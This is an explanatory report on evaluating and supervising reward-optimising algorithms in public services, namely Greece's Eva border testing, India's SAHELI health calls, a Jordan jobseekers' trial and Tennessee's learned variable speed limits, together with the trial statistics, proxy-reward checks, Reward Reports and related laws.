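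These trials need to be surprisingly large. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people, and each person has a 40% chance of listening to a health message without a call. In one group, a rule selects 50 people for calls, and each call raises that person's chance of listening from 40% to 60%. The calls add 10 listeners on average. But the difference between the two groups would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 22 listeners, mostly because of the 950 people in each group whom the rule would not call. To make the effect about twice the standard deviation, the trial would need about 20,000 people in each group and 1,000 calls.

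A second difficulty is that people's results are linked, because whether a woman gets a call depends on who else is in her group. Standard statistical tests assume that results are independent. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) argues that, because of this link, each group provides only one independent observation of its allocation rule, however many people it contains.

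### Reassigning people after the trial

Mate and colleagues' remedy starts with the people whom the choice of rule didn't affect. Suppose 900 people in each group would have gone without a call under either rule. By chance, 380 of the 900 listen in the first group and 340 in the second. The rules can't have caused this gap of 40, but an ordinary comparison of the two groups includes it.

If two of these people swapped groups, nobody's help would change, so we already have the results of that imaginary trial. Averaging over every such swap is equivalent to assigning each of the 1,800 people the average outcome for all of them. Each group then has 360 listeners among these people, and the gap disappears.

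When a trial has several rounds, a person is eligible for swapping only if her score falls on the same side of both groups' cut-offs in every round. She can then swap only with people who got help in the same rounds. The researchers must be able to calculate everyone's score under both rules, and each score must depend only on that person's own characteristics and history. Helping one person must not affect another's result either. That assumption is reasonable for most phone calls but not for infections, since detecting one infected traveller may protect many other people.

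Mate and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average and never less precise than comparing the groups directly. They tested it on simulated patients based on tuberculosis records from Mumbai. Researchers using the direct comparison would have had to average between two and 13 separate trials to match its precision.

Inverse propensity weighting has also been adapted to trials with a single round. The rule isn't random, but the make-up of each group is random, so a computer can redraw the groups many times and count how often each person would get help. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated difference between two rules, with 1,000 simulated patients in each group.

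| Share of patients helped | Direct comparison | Reassignment | Inverse propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 4.5 | 8.8 |

Weighting is most precise when help is scarce. It is least precise when a quarter of patients get help, because the two rules then disagree about more people and some weights become extreme. The researchers calculated these figures after limiting the estimated chances to between 1% and 99%, which introduces a slight bias. The adaptation fails altogether when there are several rounds, because nobody knows how other people would have fared in a different group.

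When the researchers reanalysed the first Indian trial, their estimate of how many engagement drops SAHELI's calls prevented rose from 622 to 815. The new figure is probably closer to the truth, but they gave no confidence interval for it. It also compares SAHELI's calls only with making no calls, so the comparison with calls in rotation remains as doubtful as before.

### Comparing the people a rule would have chosen

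*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler remedy. Researchers run the rule on the comparison group too, record whom it picks, and give those people nothing. They then estimate the effect of one call as

(total result of the k people called − total result of the k people picked but not called) / k.

In the example of two groups of 1,000, this means comparing 50 people with 50 others. The expected gain is still 10 listeners, but the standard deviation falls from about 22 to about 5.

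The method requires randomly assigned groups, and everyone the rule picks for help must get it. The larger Indian study of health behaviour, which Verma and colleagues summarise, used this method to compare women but left out those who didn't answer the health worker's call.

In simulations with 5,000 people per group and help for a fifth of them, Boehmer and colleagues found that their method gave confidence intervals 33% to 42% as wide as those from comparing whole groups. When help was very scarce, the gain was as much as eightfold. In unusual cases the method is less precise than a whole-group comparison, so they also offer a hybrid of the two.

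The simulations suggest that linked results matter less than researchers had feared. Intervals from whole-group comparisons contained the true effect about 95% of the time, as they should, even though the researchers had calculated them from a single trial. Imprecision was the bigger problem. But when the analysis adjusted for differences between participants, as the original analyses in India did, the whole-group intervals in one simulation missed the true effect about ten percentage points more often than they should have.

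The approach also lets researchers test rules they hadn't thought of when the trial began. If everyone in one group gets help, researchers can later apply any scoring rule to both groups and compare the people it ranks highest in each. A health service could test several rules with one trial, although it would have to pay for many more calls.

*Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues) applies the method to the trial that led ARMMAN to adopt decision-focused learning. Each of two rules had selected 1,800 of 3,000 women for calls over six weeks. The researchers could not show that the older rule's calls had any effect over ten weeks on the women who received them, and the evidence of an effect from the newer rule's calls was borderline. Among women called in the first week, or in the first few weeks, the newer rule's calls clearly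 increased listening.

This makes sense because a rule that ranks people well calls the most responsive ones first, and by the time it has called 60% of a group, it has reached many whom a call hardly helps. But the researchers examined several overlapping sets of weeks, and their proofs cover only the simplest case, the women called in the first week without adjustment for their characteristics. A clear effect for one rule and a doubtful one for the other also doesn't prove that the first rule is better. Proving it requires an interval for the difference between the two effects, which the full 2024 version explains how to calculate.

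### Checking a reward against the outcome

If a trial measures only the reward, making it more precise improves the estimate of the system's effect on the reward but doesn't provide any new information about the outcome. Learning whether the reward is a good one requires data on both the reward and the outcome.

Companies face the same problem when they train a bandit on an early signal but care about a purchase weeks later. In August 2026 researchers at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, published a procedure for comparing candidate rewards before a live test. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) starts from past records in which chance decided who got which message, and runs five checks in order:

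| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Direction | Options that earn more reward also do better on the late outcome |
| Need for a contextual bandit | Choosing by person beats giving everybody the best single option |
| Learning speed | The reward arrives often enough for the algorithm to learn from it |
| Honest margins of error | The records can reveal a difference of the expected size |
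| Delay | The test lasts long enough for both the reward and the outcome to arrive |

The check on direction compares options rather than people because a reward can predict which people will do well later and still favour the wrong option. This is known as the surrogate paradox.

Lee and colleagues found this fault in a reward that was already in use, though for an app's phone notifications rather than a public service. Users who produced the same-day signal were more likely to buy later, but ranking the five notifications by that signal and by later purchases gave nearly opposite orders. The correlation between the rankings was about −0.8, where −1 means exactly opposite. The reward was therefore steering the bandit towards the notifications that sold least. Measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation positive.

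With only five messages, the correlation could be due to chance. Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time. The researchers treat the result as a warning. Their procedure can reject a reward but can't prove that one is good.

The check on learning speed replays old records in order. The algorithm chooses an option for each person, and if its choice matches what the person actually got, it learns from the result. Otherwise it skips the record. In one simulation, two rewards favoured the same option, but one was available for every person and the other for only 10%. They tied when judged on all the data at once, but in the replay the reward available for everyone was 50 percentage points ahead early on.

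To test whether a contextual bandit was needed, the researchers simulated people who all responded to messages in the same way. The bandit still beat random choice by 11.6%, but only because it avoided poor messages. It did no better than sending everyone the best single message. Comparing a targeted policy only with random assignment can therefore make targeting look useful even when everyone responds the same way.

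The procedure also shows that a narrow margin of error can be misleading. The researchers used click records from a fashion website to estimate the click rate of a policy whose true rate was 0.420%. A purely statistical model gave an interval from 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the true rate. Intervals from inverse propensity weighting were about 20 times wider but included it. The researchers prefer a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts with a model's prediction and uses weighting to correct its errors. This estimate is right on average if either the model or the chances of selection are right.

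Thumbtack then used the procedure to choose a reward for a new set of five messages. A one-day reward would again have favoured messages that did only moderately or badly after 25 days. With the chosen reward, the trained policy beat random assignment by 43% in one segment of users, but the researchers picked out that segment afterwards. There was no overall business gain, which the researchers attribute to the messages being too similar in the segment that produced most of the sales. They had not run the decisive experiment, which would randomly assign users to a bandit with either the old reward or the new one.

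### Applying the check to public services

The check on direction is easy to apply to the Jordan trial because its researchers surveyed the same people more than once. Ranked by Syrians' employment at six weeks, the options from best to worst were cash, the nudge, no extra help and information. At four months the order was cash, information, the nudge and no extra help. The correlation between these rankings is positive, at 0.4, but with four options one at least this high would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The ranking at two months was the same as at four months. That favours the two-month reward, though many of the differences behind these rankings were too small to distinguish from chance.

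SAHELI is harder to check because it chooses among people instead of messages. A check would have to show whether the women whose listening rises most after a call also gain the most in health. ARMMAN could divide women into five bands by their scores and compare the gains in listening and in health within each band. The largest survey so far reached about 1,550 women, which would leave about 155 women who were called and 155 who were not in each band. For a habit that a quarter of the women have, such as taking calcium after delivery, the margin of error in each band would be about ten percentage points, larger than the gains of five to seven points that the study reported for all the women together.

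## Who supervised these systems, and could they change the objective?

Discovering that a reward is a poor guide to the outcome helps only if somebody has the authority to change the reward. The table compares who held that authority in five arrangements. Two of them appear for the first time in this section: the usual rules for a clinical trial, and a system that has set speed limits on a Tennessee motorway since 2024.

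| System | Who approved the reward | Who watched the results | Who could override a decision | Who could change the reward midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Greece | Designers and government | Designers and the government's experts | Border agents could add tests | Designers and officials, who kept it all season |
| SAHELI, India | Researchers and ARMMAN | Both, in regular reviews | Nobody did in routine use | Both, though they changed only the constraints |
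| Jobseekers' trial, Jordan | Researchers, guided by the charity and its donors | Researchers | Nobody, since chance had to decide | Researchers, by departing from a public plan |
| Speed limits, Tennessee | Researchers | Researchers and control-room staff | Fixed rules and control-room staff | Researchers, through a tested software release |
| Clinical trials | Sponsor, ethics committee and often a regulator | An independent committee | A patient's doctor | Sponsor, with fresh approval |

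### Automatic lists, human reviews

Eva's designers met the Greek government's expert committee twice a week, but no official approved each day's list of travellers to test. Bastani and colleagues explain that Eva produced the list at the start of the day because remote ports lacked reliable internet. Border staff therefore couldn't ask for a new one in the afternoon. People still decided which countries' travellers needed a test before departure.

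Officials followed Eva on dashboards. One chart listed traveller types in order of risk and showed how many of each Eva had selected for testing and how many would arrive untested, so officials could easily see whether it was testing hundreds of people from a country that looked safe. The chart could not show how much harm each infection would do, because Eva never estimated it.

Some of the constraints were harder to change than the reward formula, which was a piece of code. The government had contracted 32 laboratories and judged it too expensive and risky to rearrange them in mid-summer.

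In India, review boards at Google and ARMMAN gave ethical approval for the SAHELI studies. The system then ran with no manual intervention, according to Verma and colleagues. Each week, a scheduled program produced a list of women, and an app divided it at random among the health workers. The workers tried to reach each woman up to three times.

The researchers and ARMMAN reviewed the system regularly, and most of the problems they reported were in the data. Results were once poor because the structure of ARMMAN's database had changed. In trials before the launch, sudden jumps in listening turned out to result from network outages. The team then removed from the training data any group of women whose average listening changed by more than 20% within a week. Verma and colleagues concluded that the charity's staff were better placed than the researchers to notice results that made no sense.

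Staff can do that only if they know what the system optimizes. One health worker told interviewers that "we are targeting those who need this call the most", but SAHELI ranks women by expected gain from a call, not by need. A health worker who thinks the list is ranked by need will assume that any woman missing from it doesn't need a call.

### Plans that hold a reward in place

Before the trial, the researchers in Jordan published a plan naming employment at six weeks as their outcome. Such plans prevent cherry-picking. If a programme has no effect and researchers survey people three times, choosing afterwards which survey counts raises their chance of finding a "significant" effect from 5% to about 14%, assuming the surveys are independent.

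The plan also kept the algorithm learning from the six-week survey, which later surveys suggested was a poor guide. But researchers can judge a trial by one outcome and use another as the algorithm's reward. They could plan to switch the reward to employment at two months once 500 people have answered the two-month survey. Analysts could still estimate each option's effect if the researchers recorded everyone's odds of assignment. The designers of I-SPY 2 similarly planned from the start to replace estimates from early scans with results from surgery.

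Many clinical trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians independent of the people running the trial. The committee sees the results for each treatment, which the trial's own staff usually don't. It can recommend stopping the trial if a treatment is harmful, clearly works or has little chance of being shown to work. The sponsor makes the final decision.

The committee mainly decides whether the trial continues. E9, the international drug regulators' guideline on trial statistics, says that redefining the main outcome after seeing results by treatment will almost always be unacceptable. A committee that doubts a surrogate outcome can therefore stop a trial more easily than it can correct the reward. Stopping the algorithm need not stop a public service. ARMMAN, for example, could go back to calling women in rotation while it investigated a problem.

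### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The Tennessee Department of Transportation uses 67 sets of overhead signs to vary the speed limit on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Lowering the limit in steps ahead of a queue gives drivers time to slow down. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that began controlling the signs on 8 March 2024. The program shows in unusual detail how a public authority can put limits on a learned policy, although it doesn't ration anything.

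Each sign location has its own controller, and all the controllers use the same policy. Every 30 seconds, a controller receives the speed and density of traffic at its own location and at the next one upstream. It also receives the limit the next controller downstream has just set. It then sets its own limit to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The controllers set their limits in order, starting with the one farthest downstream, so that limits can fall gradually towards a queue.

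The policy learned in a traffic simulator, on a seven-mile road with eight controllers, where only 5% of drivers deliberately obeyed the signs. Researchers then put the finished policy on the real road. The reward therefore shaped the policy during training, as Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, set out:

r = 0.2·A + 0.3·S + 0.5·M

A, for adaptability, is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30. Otherwise it is zero. S, for safety, is positive when limits step down properly towards a queue. If a limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, S is −2 for every 10 mph of difference. M, for mobility, rises with the speed of traffic v, capped at 70 mph:

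M = (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1)

It is 0 for stationary traffic, 0.38 at 35 mph and 1 at 70 mph.

Mobility has the largest weight and adaptability the smallest, but the terms have different scales. Mobility adds at most 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, to the reward, while showing the wrong limit in a queue subtracts 0.2 × 10, or 2. An official who approved the weights without seeing the formulas could easily misread the priorities.

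The researchers chose the weights by trying different combinations and keeping one that performed well. They judged the trained policy in simulation by queue length and by how sharply speeds differed between neighbouring stretches of road. None of the three reward terms counts crashes. The safety term rewards an orderly sequence of posted speed limits, whether or not drivers slow down.

### Rules around the policy

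The road authority's influence is clearest in four rules that the signs must obey:

| Rule | Where it comes from | What happens to the program's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fall by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next | Federal manual on traffic signs | The program cannot select a limit that breaks the rule |
| Limits stay close to the actual speed of traffic | Traffic control centre | Software adjusts some choices of 30 or 70 |
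| No limit exceeds the maximum for that stretch | Road design, or control-room staff during roadworks and other events | Software lowers the limit to the maximum |
| No single sign shows a higher limit than the signs on both sides | Local design requirements | Software lowers it to the higher of the two neighbours |

For example, drivers approaching a queue may see 70, 60 and 50, but not 70, 50 and 30. The reward already penalised breaking this rule, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* that the policy could still break it, so they removed the forbidden choices. Lambert and colleagues give a general reason not to rely on penalties alone: designers find it hard to anticipate where a system will face the choice that leads to an unsafe event.

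The rule about matching traffic speed makes the limits easy to explain to motorists, but it excludes more inventive ways to break up waves of stop-and-go traffic. The authority preferred limits that drivers would understand.

The next table shows the share of the program's roughly 34 million choices in the first six months that the software did not change.

| Signs and times | Westbound | Eastbound |
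|---|---|---|
| All signs, whole day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, whole day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the policy was in control "up to 98%" of the time. The figures for all signs are lower because six sign locations in each direction have a maximum below 70. The policy was trained as if every sign could show 70, so when traffic is light it keeps choosing limits that are too high for those stretches, and these are routinely corrected.

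The peak-hour figures matter more, because the right limit on a clear road is simply the maximum. During peak hours, the software changed 13.5% of eastbound choices even on signs with a 70 mph maximum, nearly always to bring the limit closer to the speed of traffic. None of these percentages measures how often the federal rule affected a choice, because they count choices from the shortened list of limits as the program's own.

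Training the policy took about 12.5 hours on one computer, but a new version then runs for about a month on live data without controlling the signs, and must pass a checklist of tests with the control centre's software before it goes into service. The team had put 16 software releases through this process by December 2024. The control centre's software also checks every limit before posting it.

### Warnings, crashes and delay

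The clearest measured benefit is better warnings. Zhang and colleagues counted a success when a car passed a sign showing 30 mph and was going to slow to below 30 mph before the next sign. Over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned policy succeeded 88.6% of the time. The earlier rule-based program, which ran in parallel without controlling the signs, would have succeeded 74.4% of the time. False warnings were rare with both, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

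These figures came from roadside cameras that track individual vehicles. When the researchers used the radar data that the program relies on, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%. An authority that checked the program using only that radar data would have missed most of its failures. Giving the program the more detailed camera data would also have raised its true success rate to 94.0%.

The learned policy responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old program. The control centre typically recorded such events more than nine minutes after they began. Some of its staff now treat an unexpected change in the signs as an alarm and check nearby cameras. This is useful, but it means they partly rely on the system they supervise to decide where to look.

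The evidence on crashes is weaker:

| Crashes per month | Year before variable limits | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When the signs showed, or would have shown, a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in the crash rate, which appears to come from adding the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second. Comparing the two changes as ratios gives a relative fall of about 24%. The total for the first two rows went from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. If crashes vary independently, the fall in the first row alone could easily be due to chance. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier incident, halved, and that is harder to attribute to chance.

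None of this shows that reinforcement learning prevented crashes. The variable limits began on 20 June 2023, so the old program controlled the signs for more than eight of the twelve months in the "after" column. The researchers pooled the two periods to get a larger sample and describe the results as preliminary.

They also didn't report whether the learned policy shortened real journeys. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay over eight congested days on a 5.6-kilometre stretch of the same road. The saving would have been between half a minute and two minutes per vehicle, depending on the day. These figures come from a model and don't measure what the deployed program achieved. The requirement to match limits to current speeds may prevent the program from achieving the full reduction.

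### A running record of the objective

Lambert and colleagues recommend a document called the Reward Report, which would bring this kind of information together. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) described it as a document designers would write before deployment so that other people could debate the objective. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) changed the proposal to a record that designers keep updating while the system runs. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) cites the Reward Report as an example of documentation that tracks a system after deployment.

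A Reward Report has six sections, covering basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, the technical design, the evaluation, and maintenance. Designers use it to explain how they scaled and combined the terms of a reward, which would have revealed the misleading weights on Interstate 24. They also list "oversight metrics", which are measures that matter but aren't in the reward, and explain why they left them out.

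SAHELI has no published Reward Report, but one might contain entries like these:

| Item in the report | Possible entry for SAHELI |
|---|---|
| Performance metric | Number of women who listen for more than 30 seconds in a week |
| Oversight metrics | Health outcomes; share of calls going to women with no schooling |
| Known failure | The program mistakes a network outage for loss of interest |
| Recourse | How a woman can ask for a call if the program doesn't select her |
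| Trigger for a review | Women with no schooling make up a smaller share of calls than of enrolments |
| Changelog | Minimum gap between calls raised from three weeks to twelve, with the reason |

The trigger is the most useful item for supervision, because it commits the charity in advance to review the objective if a specified event occurs. Gilbert and colleagues also suggest giving a defined group the power to demand an audit. Without such a group, the people who designed the system would write the report, and nobody would have to act on it.

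The published examples of Reward Reports cover Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a hypothetical system for merging traffic. The questions about BlenderBot 3 include what it would have to say before its designers took it offline, and who could veto its operation. No public agency appears to have published a Reward Report for a system it runs. The American tax agency would be an obvious candidate, since official reviewers criticised it for not recording its trade-offs.

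The Tennessee team published the deployed program's code and a recording of its inputs and choices during a typical morning peak, so outsiders can reproduce each speed limit. They would still need the kind of explanation a Reward Report asks for to learn why the designers preferred one set of weights to another.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring an agency to disclose its objective. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare; systems that assess the health risk posed by people entering a member state; and safety components in road traffic management. The Act would probably cover a new Eva and might cover a European version of the Tennessee system. Its preamble says systems for administrative proceedings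 by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

The developer of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation that includes "what the system is designed to optimise for". This is nearly a legal duty to write down the reward. Regulators can request the documentation, but the public can't see it. A public register states each system's purpose and briefly describes how it works, but entries for border systems go in a restricted section.

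The Act also requires human oversight, including the ability to override or stop a system. Most public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A system needs a new assessment if its developer makes a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and that alters the system's purpose or affects its compliance. Replacing the reward could require a new assessment, but learning within limits set in advance would not.

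These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the uses listed here until December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, agencies don't yet have to comply in December 2026. European data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made entirely by computer.

France goes further for decisions about individuals. Someone affected by an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask the agency which parameters it applied to their case and how it weighted them. The answer would show why the person got a particular score, but not necessarily what a learning system was rewarded for when it learned those weights.

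The United States has no general federal law on how public agencies allocate services with AI. Federal agencies follow instructions from the White House budget office, which issued a memorandum in April 2025 giving them a year to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, a written impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must state the system's purpose and expected benefits in the assessment, and they publish yearly inventories of their AI, with some exemptions. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish a reward function or its weights, and it doesn't bind state agencies such as the Tennessee Department of Transportation.

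India has no AI law of this kind either. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the state process personal data to provide benefits and services, subject to standards such as accuracy and security. Under rules issued in November 2025, most of the Act's duties start in May 2027. Organisations that handle the most data or the most sensitive data will then have to check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights, but they won't have to publish what those algorithms maximise.

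India's Right to Information Act requires public authorities to give people reasons for administrative decisions that affect them, but it generally does not cover a charity unless the government controls or substantially funds it. A woman whom SAHELI never selects for a call would therefore probably have no legal right to find out what the system was maximising.
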